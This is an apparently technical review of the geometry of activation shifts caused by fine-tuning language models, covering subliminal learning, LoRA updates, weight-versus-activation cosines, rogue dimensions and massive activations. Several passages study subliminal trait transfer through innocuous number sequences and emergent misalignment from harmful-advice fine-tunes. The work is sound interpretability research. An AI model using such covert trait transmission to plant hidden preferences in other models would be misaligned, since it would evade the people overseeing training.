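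The choice of optimiser can affect whether a model acquires a trait during fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs that never mention it. The researchers gave each teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and had it write only sequences of numbers. Students trained on these numbers with Adam acquired the preference, and their mean activation shift aligned with the vector that the instruction adds to the teacher's activations. Students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similar loss but did not acquire the preference.

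Blank and colleagues attribute the failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which drowned out a weak but consistent signal along the teacher's vector. They note that other researchers did get subliminal learning from plain gradient descent after tuning it, but they couldn't replicate that result. The effect on activations was also weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights. A single step of gradient descent therefore doesn't reliably predict which constant vector a real fine-tune acquires, even if it explains why there is one.

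Only two matrices in each transformer layer write directly to the residual stream. The others feed into an attention pattern or a nonlinear activation function, where the effect of a constant shift depends on the text. The residual stream carries a constant shift forward unchanged, but each later layer responds to it by adding a shift that varies between texts. The total shift could therefore vary more across inputs in deeper layers.

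### Evidence that fine-tunes add a constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what a LoRA adds to a model. They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks from which a model can infer something that no single example states. In one task, the model learns the distances between other cities and "City 12345", then has to name the city. In another, it learns to always choose the cautious option, then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They confined the LoRA to one matrix in one layer so that its contribution would be easy to isolate.

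For most of the tasks, the vector that the LoRA added was recorded at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Across the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity almost always had an absolute value close to 1. The LoRA therefore moves activations along one line, even on text unrelated to the task.

This test uses absolute values, which drop the sign, so a LoRA that pushes forwards on one token and backwards on another would still pass. So would one that pushes much harder on some tokens than on others. Wang and colleagues therefore also averaged the added vectors into one fixed vector and added that to the original model. On a task about inferring Python functions, this vector matched the LoRA in early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well. A fixed vector trained from scratch did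 at least as well as the LoRA on every task without a hidden trigger.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal or colour. The students saw no images in training, yet their representations of unrelated images moved towards their teacher's favourite. To find out why, the team separated the constant part of each student's shift from the rest, using the mean shift on text tokens as the constant vector.

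They then took 100 pictures of scenes and clouds and, for each one, found the ten most similar photos in a pool of 240 animal photos. After training, the share of these neighbours that showed the student's animal was 6.24 percentage points higher than for students of other animals. Adding only the constant vector to the original model raised this share by 7.65 points. The rest of the shift, which varies from token to token, lowered it by 1.11 points. On this measure, the constant vector accounts for the whole effect.

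A constant vector can account for most of a change in behaviour but less than half of the shift in activations. Along the direction that separates images of the student's animal from other images, the mean shift made up 81% of the squared shift on individual images, but over the full residual stream it made up only 44%. The text-token vector also had a cosine of 0.35 with the student's mean shift on image tokens.

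In a related test on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then tried to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt from the shifts on training prompts. Using the mean training shift and the 128 strongest components around it, they reached a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shift at the last prompt token. In these models' 5,120 dimensions, 128 random directions would reach about 0.16. But 128 components can describe many different shifts, so this supports a common subspace more than a single constant vector.

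Zhang and colleagues' other results fit the derivation more closely. The formula gives more weight to training activations that resemble the new text, so texts that resemble the training prompts should shift more like those prompts. They found this pattern at layer 32 of 64, where the overlap between an evaluation prompt and the training prompts before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the evaluation prompt's shift. Overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. Adding the mean training shift to the original activations also brought them closer to their fine-tuned values at layer 32, but less reliably in the last layer. Nonlinear layers would produce this decline with depth, although the results cover only three combinations of model and data, all harmful.

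The shift is also fairly constant along a text. For a copy of Qwen3 1.7B trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes, researchers averaged the shift at each of the first 256 token positions over 10,000 unrelated documents, then computed the cosines between positions. Only the first token's shift had a notably different direction, and the later ones largely converged. The first token is unusual in any case, because many other tokens attend to it and its activation vector is extremely long. These cosines compare averages over many documents, so they don't measure how similar the shift is from one document to another.

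*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports an experiment that helps explain why training doesn't confine the shift to the texts where it helps. The researchers replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along the mean shift with the starting model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary pretraining text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model but raised it slightly in Gemma 3 1B, by about as much as replacing the activations along a control direction did. At least in the Qwen and Llama models, then, the constant shift helps on the fine-tuning data but does harm on other text, and training on narrow data doesn't penalise that harm.

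Mixing unrelated text into the training data penalizes a constant shift. Once the shift starts to worsen predictions on the unrelated text, the error signals from that text oppose it and cancel part of Σ g_t. The team found that adding one pretraining document for every ten fine-tuning documents considerably weakened the traces of the fine-tune. With two pretraining documents for every fine-tuning document, the effect of adding the mean shift to a model was close to baseline. However, the mixture also made the false facts harder for the Llama model to learn.

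### From one fine-tune to several

A common mean explains why one fine-tune shifts many texts alike. It doesn't explain why two fine-tunes would shift them in the same direction. After one step on dataset A and one on dataset B from the same starting model, the constant shifts are −η|μ|² Σ_A g_t and −η|μ|² Σ_B g_t. The factor |μ|² affects only their length, so

cos(δ_A, δ_B) = cos(Σ_A g_t, Σ_B g_t)

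Suppose the error signals add up to (1, 0) for arithmetic and (0, 1) for medical advice. Each fine-tune then moves all texts in a single direction, but the two fine-tunes' directions are perpendicular, however anisotropic the model is.

We also can't assume that error signals have a strong common mean of their own. Cao and colleagues found that the mean is weaker in output gradients than in activations. Even identical training data doesn't guarantee the same constant vector. When Wang and colleagues trained fixed vectors for the same Python function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another.

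Amjith and colleagues' students agreed more closely. A student's constant vector had a cosine of 0.35 with its own shift on image tokens and 0.31 with the shifts of students that had learned other traits, so most of this modest agreement did not depend on the trait. But these students all trained on number sequences in the same format, so their error signals had much in common. Fine-tuning on arithmetic and on medical advice would produce the same agreement only if their error signals also added up to similar vectors.

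## Why weight changes can look unrelated while activation shifts agree

Altaf found that weight updates from fine-tuning on unrelated data are almost at right angles to one another, although some of their strongest directions overlap. This may be surprising for fine-tunes that shift activations the same way, because training changes only a model's weights.

He trained all the weights of two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with each document's words scrambled. For each model, every main run used the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of training tokens. He repeated the runs on the first three kinds once, with a new seed and a new sample of data.

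Comparisons of weight changes depend on numerical precision. In Altaf's first attempt, 16-bit storage rounded away so many small changes that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. He then switched to 32-bit weights.

He compared the updates in two ways. The signed cosine is the cosine similarity of two matrix updates, each written as one long list of numbers. The subspace overlap, introduced earlier, compares the 16 strongest output directions of each update. The table gives averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices.

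| Pair of updates | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.189 | 0.420 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Instructions and scrambled text | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
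| Wikipedia and scrambled text | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and random directions | – | – | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wikipedia and scrambled text have a higher cosine than the other mixed pairs because they contain the same documents. The other pairs' cosines are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.006, but if the updates had random directions, the average over Qwen's 168 matrices would typically be only about 0.0001 from zero. The overlaps are four to six times the random level.

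Two models' weight changes can have a low cosine similarity even when the models were trained on the same kind of data. The two Wikipedia runs on Qwen, which shared 1% of their training rows, had a cosine of only 0.08. A low weight cosine is therefore weak evidence that two models learned different things.

### What the two measures compare

We can write any matrix update as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ. Each piece responds to inputs along the unit vector v, moves the output along the unit vector u, and has strength σ. Suppose two updates have one piece each, both of strength 1. Then

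weight cosine = (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂)

subspace overlap = (u₁ · u₂)²

and their shifts on an input x are u₁(v₁ · x) and u₂(v₂ · x).

The weight cosine is zero whenever v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, even if both updates move the output in the same direction. For example, let m and p be perpendicular unit vectors, with v₁ = (m + p)/√2 and v₂ = (m − p)/√2, and let both updates have the output direction u. The weight cosine is 0 and the overlap is 1. Both updates shift the output by u/√2 on the input m, but on the input p the first shifts it by u/√2 and the second by −u/√2.

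The dot product of two weight updates equals the average dot product of the activation shifts they produce over inputs spread evenly across all directions. A model's real activations cluster around a common mean instead. Two updates can produce similar shifts for that mean and still have a weight cosine near zero, because the mean is only one of a thousand or more input directions.

The subspace overlap has a different weakness because, as noted earlier, it ignores sign. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to split weight updates into shared and unique parts. It selects shared directions by the squared cosines of the angles between the updates' output spaces, and squaring discards the sign. The split is still useful because subtracting only the unique part of a toxic fine-tune reduced a language model's toxicity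 by 47% while preserving its general knowledge.

In Altaf's runs, an overlap of 0.20 equals about three shared output directions out of 16, where chance would give less than one. He concludes that these are directions "that fine-tuning uses in general". The overlap between input directions was smaller for runs on different data. Those runs could still share an input direction, since one shared direction out of 16 adds only 0.06 to the overlap.

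### What scrambled text shows about concentrated updates

Altaf mainly studies rank, the number of independent directions an update uses, and the result depends heavily on how rank is measured. If we count every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest, the instruction update in Qwen uses 97% of the available directions, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the update's squared length, compared with 0.6% for noise. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

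Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates, with the strongest direction accounting for 9% of the squared length in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. Models can learn little from scrambled text beyond word frequencies, and these models fitted it poorly, so a concentrated update is not evidence that a model has learned a skill or a value.

The result would also make sense if training on scrambled text mostly made a constant correction. As the derivation for one layer showed, the part of the gradient that moves all inputs alike is a single piece, and it might make up a larger share of the update when word order carries no information. Altaf didn't test this idea or explain the result.

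He tested whether the updates push predictions towards frequent words. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest output direction of one matrix type had an average correlation with word frequency of 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Random directions stay below about 0.19 in 95% of cases. Word frequency therefore doesn't explain why scrambled text stands out, though it may be one reason that output directions overlap.

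The strongest pieces can't be the same for different datasets. If the instruction and scrambled-text updates in Qwen shared their strongest piece, and it made up 4.2% of the first update's squared length and 9% of the second's, that piece alone would contribute √(0.042 × 0.09), or about 0.06, to the weight cosine. The measured cosine is 0.002, so any piece they share must be far weaker, unless the rest of the two updates happens to cancel its contribution.

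### The universal subspace and LoRA's starting point

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks of one architecture use a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, whatever their task. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 fine-tunes of LLaMA 3 8B and 500 LoRAs for Mistral 7B. Each LoRA had rank 16 and learned a different language task.

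For each layer, they stacked the 16 rows of the LoRA matrix A from all 500 adapters, subtracted the average row from each of these 8,000 vectors and ran PCA. They analysed the matrix B separately in the same way. They report that most of the information lies in 16 or fewer directions in every layer, but give no percentage of variance for that claim.

As baselines, the researchers used a reference curve for models that learn independent directions and a "secondary subspace" made of the directions left after removing the strongest. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse than those rebuilt from the strongest. The researchers also used directions from 450 adapters to rebuild adapters for nine other tasks, which they had left out of the analysis. The rebuilt adapters scored 72.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 73.7 for the originals.

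However, 16 is also the rank of each adapter. LoRA starts A at random values. If all 500 adapters started with the same A and training barely changed it, the 8,000 rows would be 500 near-copies of the same 16 vectors, so 16 directions would hold almost all the variance, whatever the tasks. If each adapter started with a different random A, the rows would initially spread over all 4,096 dimensions.

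Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, show that this artefact can occur. They trained LoRAs for LLaMA 2 7B on classification and on summarisation. The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when the runs shared a random seed, but A matrices from different seeds had little in common, even for the same task. A also changed very little between the second training step and the last. Earlier papers had attributed its similarity across tasks to shared knowledge. *SEQR* (2025), a paper on choosing between many LoRAs, cites a theoretical analysis by Zhu and colleagues that is consistent with these results: B dominates the update, and a frozen random A should work about as well as a trained one.

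Neither of the two baselines used by Kaushik and colleagues rules out shared initialisation as the source of the overlap in A. The leftover directions would perform badly whether or not initialisation caused the overlap, and the other baseline assumes independent directions, so it doesn't apply to adapters that start from the same A. Repeating the analysis on adapters known to have different seeds would show how much of the overlap comes from initialisation.

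The artefact can't explain everything. A few adapters would be enough to recover 16 shared starting vectors, yet the score for left-out tasks kept rising, from 55.8 with 50 adapters to 72.3 with 450. B also starts at zero, so it has no random starting directions. Ban and Ji's finding that B matrices stayed relatively similar across tasks and seeds is therefore better evidence for common output directions, but their similarity measure ignores sign.

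Sharing the same A doesn't by itself make activation shifts agree either. For an input m, two adapters with the same A produce the shifts B₁(Am) and B₂(Am), which can point in any direction.

Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that many different pairs of factors give the same LoRA update BA, so their LoRA results describe the stored factors and not necessarily the update itself. For the fully trained models, they decompose the weights instead of the updates. Fine-tunes of one checkpoint share its starting weights W₀, and the simpler version of the method, which decomposes one side of each matrix, leaves most of W₀ in place even after subtracting the average. A subspace common to 50 LLaMA fine-tunes could therefore largely reflect LLaMA's starting weights.

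The weight updates themselves look less uniform. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (Wang, Zou and Li, 2026) describes several tasks' updates with one set of input directions and measures how strongly each task's update responds to each direction. The updates respond about equally to most directions, but the 10% with the most uneven responses hold 53% of the total squared length in an example layer of Llama 3.2 3B and 77% in one of a vision transformer. Much of the size of these updates is therefore in directions that a few tasks dominate, which fits Altaf's low cosines. Even where the responses are equally strong, the updates may move the output in different ways, because the measure records only the size of the response.

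### How a weak shared piece can dominate the activation shift

A simple model can reconcile nearly orthogonal weight updates with similar activation shifts. Suppose fine-tune i changes one weight matrix by

ΔW_i = a c mᵀ + N_i

where m is a unit vector along the mean input and c is a unit vector along the output direction that all the fine-tunes share. The number a is the strength of this shared piece. N_i contains everything else. Assume that its entries are random and independent between fine-tunes, and that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is F.

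The dot product of two such updates is about a², and each has a squared length of about a² + F². Their cosine is therefore

weight cosine ≈ a² / (a² + F²)

With a = 1 and F = 14, this gives 1/197, or about 0.005, which is within the range that Altaf measured.

On the input m, the update shifts the output by

ΔW_i m = a c + N_i m

Since N_i is random, it spreads its squared length evenly over all d input dimensions. N_i m therefore has a squared length of about F²/d, and

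activation cosine ≈ a² / (a² + F²/d)

With 1,000 input dimensions, this is 1/(1 + 0.196), or about 0.84. The shared piece is only 0.5% of the update's squared length, but all of it acts on m, while only a thousandth of the rest does. In the terms used for mean shifts, a c is the shared component and N_i m is the specific one.

Most of Qwen2.5-0.5B's matrices have 896 input dimensions. Under the same assumptions, Altaf's weight cosines of 0.003 to 0.006 between fine-tuning on instructions, Wikipedia and code would correspond to activation cosines of 0.73 to 0.84. Inputs that only roughly match m give similar results. If 90% of an input's squared length lies along m, as in the earlier single-layer example, the 0.84 falls to 0.82.

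The assumption that N_i is random matters much more. Real gradients have a strong component that acts on the mean input, and each dataset's error signals determine that component's output direction. Suppose 4% of N_i's squared length is on m, about the share that the strongest direction has in Altaf's Qwen updates, instead of 0.1%. The specific component then has a squared length of 7.84, and the activation cosine drops to 1/8.84, or 0.11. A large mean input therefore amplifies any part of an update that acts on it, whether or not other fine-tunes share that part.

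Another of Altaf's experiments confirms that real updates aren't random. When he added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B that was as large as its real post-training update, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update produces a working assistant.

Gröger and colleagues found evidence for one part of the model by training updates on 18 language models without LoRA's limit on rank. These updates used many directions, yet a vector that was the same for every input made up 95% of the squared length of what they added to activations, compared with 90% for LoRA. So an update can be spread across many directions in the weights and still add nearly the same vector for every input. But both a c and N_i m are constant across inputs, so this result doesn't show how much of the constant other fine-tunes share. Even LoRAs with random weights shifted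 activations fairly uniformly across inputs on the team's 17 tasks. The average cosine between each input's shift and the mean shift was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs.

The model also covers only one matrix, while the residual stream sums the outputs of many layers. If ten layers had equally strong shared pieces pointing the same way, and their remainders were unrelated, the cosine would rise from 0.11 to 0.56. This also assumes that c is similar from layer to layer.

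The worked example shows that activation shifts can agree strongly even when weight cosines are tiny. It doesn't prove that a shared piece causes the agreement, because it assumes that c exists. To look for a shared effect in real updates, researchers could multiply each of Altaf's updates by the mean input of its matrix and compute cosines between the resulting vectors for different datasets. High cosines would show that the updates already produce similar shifts within individual layers. If the cosines were low but the models' activation shifts still agreed, the agreement would have to arise as later layers process the shifts.

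## Outlier dimensions, massive activations and amplification by later layers

Two mean shifts can have a high cosine similarity because both are dominated by the same coordinate out of thousands. Fine-tunes can also look similar because later layers amplify many different changes in the activations along the same few directions. In both cases, most of the similarity would come from the starting model and reveal little about what the training sets have in common.

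### How one coordinate can dominate a cosine

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so we can work out where it comes from. Timkey and van Schijndel define the contribution of coordinate i as

CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

and these contributions add up to the cosine.

Suppose two mean shifts each have 4,096 coordinates. Both have the value 2 on one coordinate, and the other 4,095 are random, about 0.01 in size and unrelated between the two shifts. In each shift, the random coordinates contribute 4,095 × 0.0001, or 0.41, to the squared length, and the shared one contributes 4. The cosine between the shifts is therefore about 4/4.41, or 0.91. Without the shared coordinate, it would be near zero, with a typical size of 0.016. Even a shared value of 0.64 would give a cosine of 0.5.

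In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four language models with 768 dimensions each. They removed the one or three dimensions with the largest contributions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last two columns of the table, 1 means the pattern of similarities stayed the same and 0 means it disappeared.

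| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest dimension | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In BERT and XLNet, a single rogue dimension largely determined which tokens counted as similar. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

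They correct for this by standardising each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosine similarities between words closer to human judgements in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also have very high variance.

An activation shift is a difference, so the mean cancels:

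(h_i − μ)/σ − (h_0 − μ)/σ = (h_i − h_0)/σ

Standardising a shift therefore only requires dividing each coordinate by its usual spread in the starting model. Suppose the shared coordinate in the example normally varies by 200 and the others by 1. Its shift of 2 becomes 0.01, the same size as the rest, and the cosine falls to almost zero. If the shared coordinate also varies by 1, the cosine stays high. Dropping the coordinate gives a cosine near zero in both cases, so standardising better distinguishes a small change in a volatile coordinate from an unusually large change in an ordinary one.

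The ranking of cosines can be informative even when rogue dimensions make their absolute level uninformative. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words by comparing a speech model's activations. In one late layer, the largest dimension averaged about 28,000. With the best layer, 55% of the ten closest recordings contained the right word, compared with 17% for standard acoustic features. The search also worked in the most anisotropic late layers.

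### Rogue dimensions, outlier features and massive activations

Besides "rogue dimensions", researchers use two other terms for unusually large activations. The first, "outlier features", comes from work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that large models in the style of OPT and BLOOM have a few very large features that an 8-bit version must preserve to work as well as the original. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces that discovery to Dettmers and colleagues in 2022.

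Massive activations, which Sun and colleagues described in 2024, are extreme values at a few coordinates on a few tokens, typically the first. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and can stay nearly constant regardless of the input text. They often occur on "attention sinks", tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention, but *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* notes that the two are not necessarily the same.

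*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that three coordinates have extreme values at the first token position, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three dimensions dominate cosine similarity between GPT-2's representations and that rogue dimensions are especially sensitive to the first position, so these may well be the same three coordinates.

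*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise in one layer and pass to later layers through the residual stream. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace them to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block. When that coordinate crosses a threshold, the block's output becomes a mixture of a few fixed columns of its weight matrix, and those columns have the shape of a massive activation. Any fine-tune that altered this coordinate would therefore change the same few outputs, whatever the training data was about.

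### What fine-tuning does to them

Fine-tuning mostly preserves large activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B with their chat and instruction-tuned versions and finds that the outliers keep their positions and almost all of their size. Subtracting the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's should therefore cancel most of the outliers.

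But a small relative change in a massive activation is still a large absolute shift. Suppose ordinary coordinates have size 1, a massive one has size 1,000, and two unrelated fine-tunes change every coordinate by 1%. The ordinary coordinates shift by 0.01 in random directions, while the massive one shifts by 10. The two fine-tunes' shifts on the first token then have a cosine of 0.996 if both increase the massive coordinate, or −0.996 if one increases it and the other reduces it.

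Averaging over many tokens weakens this effect. In a text of 128 tokens, a shift of 10 on the first token adds only 0.08 to the average. If every ordinary coordinate shifts by the same 0.01 on all tokens, the massive coordinate adds 0.015 to the cosine. But a 10% change in the massive activation would bring the cosine to about 0.6.

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* notes that new massive activations can also emerge during fine-tuning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes audio-visual speech models in which they appear, always at the same coordinates, on both the first token and uninformative tokens in the middle of the input. Excluding only the first token would not remove the activations on those later tokens.

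### How later layers amplify a disturbance

Later layers can make two shifts agree even if no coordinate is unusually large initially. A small disturbance δ in the residual stream becomes a shift of about Jδ after the next layer, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect after several layers. Normalisation limits the size of each layer's input, but the residual connection bypasses the normalisation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains that this allows a disturbance to persist and eventually grow.

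Suppose a group of layers multiplies the component of any disturbance along one input direction by 200, writes the result along a single output direction and leaves everything else unchanged. A random disturbance of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has a typical component of 1/64 along that input direction. The layers turn this into a component of about 3.1 along the output direction, while the rest of the disturbance still has a length of about 1. Two such disturbances that began at right angles now have a cosine of about 0.91 if their original components had the same sign, or about −0.91 if they had opposite signs.

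Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how strongly trained models compress disturbances in this way. They computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. They then calculated the effective rank of the product of the Jacobians,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of the total squared stretching along the i-th direction. If a matrix stretches seven directions equally and removes the rest, its effective rank is 7.

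In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. Most of this compression comes from training. OLMo's effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining. The compression also depends on how the layers turn disturbances along one direction into larger ones along another. Removing this part of each Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4.

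In seven dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.38. The three final-layer cosines estimated earlier from Xu and colleagues' benign fine-tunes are all within that range, so even the highest, 0.33, could arise without any similarity between mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

These results apply to fine-tuning only within limits. A weight change in a late layer passes through only a few further layers, so the model compresses it less. Nghiem and colleagues read LLaMA's activations at layer 14, before the later layers could act on them. A low effective rank also doesn't show that the same directions survive for every text, which a large shared mean shift would require.

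In a more direct example, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train vectors that they added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer at a time. When a vector's effect reached a much later layer, it was almost at right angles to the vector trained for that layer. Yet by the final layer, the average shifts from vectors added at any layer except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's vector, which no later layer could process, had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

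Later layers therefore turned nearly perpendicular disturbances into similar ones. However, all the vectors were trained to earn the same reward, so training may have selected vectors that had similar effects at the end of the network. Sending random vectors through the same layers would show how much vectors converge without a shared training goal.

### The random-weight-noise control

The same reasoning applies to changes in weights. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) describes the activation shift from a small weight change δθ as Dδθ, where the matrix D holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single gradient step produced an activation shift whose cosine similarity was about 0.58 with a separately constructed vector that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The similarity peaked in late layers. The content of the gradient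 and amplification by the model could both contribute to this similarity.

Random weight noise can help separate these causes because its effects pass through the same layers but don't come from training data. For each fine-tune, researchers would add random matrices of the same size as its weight updates to the starting model, measure the mean activation shift on the same texts, and repeat this many times. If the noise shifts aligned with the fine-tunes' shared component, amplification could explain the result. If they agreed with one another but pointed in a different direction, the model would have sensitive directions that don't explain the shared component.

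Matching the noise only to the size of the weight update is not enough, because noise that large can cripple a model, as it did in Altaf's experiment, and a badly damaged model may shift in ways that no ordinary fine-tune does. A second version of the control should therefore scale the noise until it shifts activations as far as the real fine-tune does. A third could keep the strengths of the update's main directions and randomise only the directions.

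In a linear approximation, reversing a disturbance reverses its effect, so simple amplification would produce negative cosines as often as positive ones. In LLaMA and Gemma, all seven of Nghiem and colleagues' datasets moved activations towards the same end of PC1. If each dataset were independently equally likely to move them either way, this would happen one time in 64 for each model. Simple amplification is therefore an unlikely explanation for the agreement, although the datasets are too similar for the 1-in-64 figure to be exact.

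A nonlinear response could still give the same sign every time. For example, damage to a finely tuned weight matrix might weaken some activation whatever the direction of the damage. To test for this, researchers could apply each noise matrix N and its reverse, −N, separately and average the two shifts. The linear effects would cancel, leaving the part of the shift that doesn't depend on the sign of N.

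*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes the closest published control. It compares three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, with matched random LoRAs. The index of agreement was 0.90 for the fine-tunes and 0.16 for the random LoRAs. Removing a component common to each group left the index at 0.90 for the fine-tunes and reduced it to 0.11 for the random LoRAs.

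The chance level for this index is 1/√5,120, or about 0.014, so the random LoRAs agreed about eleven times as much as random vectors would. Unrelated vectors would typically reach 0.16 if they were confined to about 40 dimensions. The model's layers therefore seem to produce some agreement between arbitrary weight changes, but far too little to explain 0.90. Gröger and colleagues' random LoRA, which barely aligned with trained vectors, suggests the same. But all three real fine-tunes involved harmful advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much fine-tunes on arithmetic and medicine would share beyond the random level.

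### Which tests cover the shared shift

Nghiem and colleagues' null baseline uses random directions, which spread evenly over all coordinates and have not passed through the model's layers. It therefore doesn't account for outlier coordinates or amplification.

A single coordinate could explain the high cosines between their trait profiles. If coordinate k dominated a mean shift δ, the shift's reading for each trait would be roughly δ_k times the value of that trait's direction at k. The seven readings would then have the same proportions for every fine-tune, and the profiles would have cosines near 1 or −1. The team's correction for overlapping traits wouldn't remove this pattern, because it applies the same transformation to every profile within a model. One could test this explanation by dividing each coordinate of the full shift by its standard deviation before computing the profiles,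 but the team's geometry checks don't include that step.

Massive activations on the first token are a smaller concern here, because the team read only the last token of each prompt. They are a bigger concern in Chopra's study. He pooled all token positions, so large changes on first tokens could have produced the concentration he found at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B.

No study appears to have applied the full set of controls to unrelated, benign fine-tunes. These controls include dropping or standardising large coordinates, excluding tokens with massive activations and comparing the shifts with those caused by weight noise. Most of them could be run on the original checkpoints without new training.

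### Why large coordinates can still matter

Even if a few coordinates accounted for the shared shift, it could still affect what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing rogue dimensions from the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed their predictions. But the mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT, and removing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than removing an ordinary one.

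Their method also did not remove any effect that the large coordinate has through rescaling. They set a dimension to zero by changing the parameters that a normalisation layer applies after rescaling the activation, so the large coordinate had already helped to determine the size of all the others.

If a token has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 64, and fine-tuning raises the large one to 66, normalisation shrinks the others by about 1.5%. The random changes in the earlier example were only 0.01, or 1% of a coordinate of size 1. The shared shift of 2 would therefore change every coordinate the next layer reads by more than the random changes did.

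*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) presents evidence that transformers use outliers for this kind of rescaling. Models with explicit scaling built into the architecture trained with much smaller activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests another function. It found that the growth of massive activations during pretraining closely tracked the model's accuracy under adversarial changes to its token embeddings. This correlation doesn't prove that the activations caused the robustness.

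The effect of a large coordinate probably depends on the token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that normalised layers respond mainly to an activation's direction, so a coordinate can grow very large without changing much of what the next layer computes. This is most likely on a first token where one massive value already makes up nearly the whole vector.

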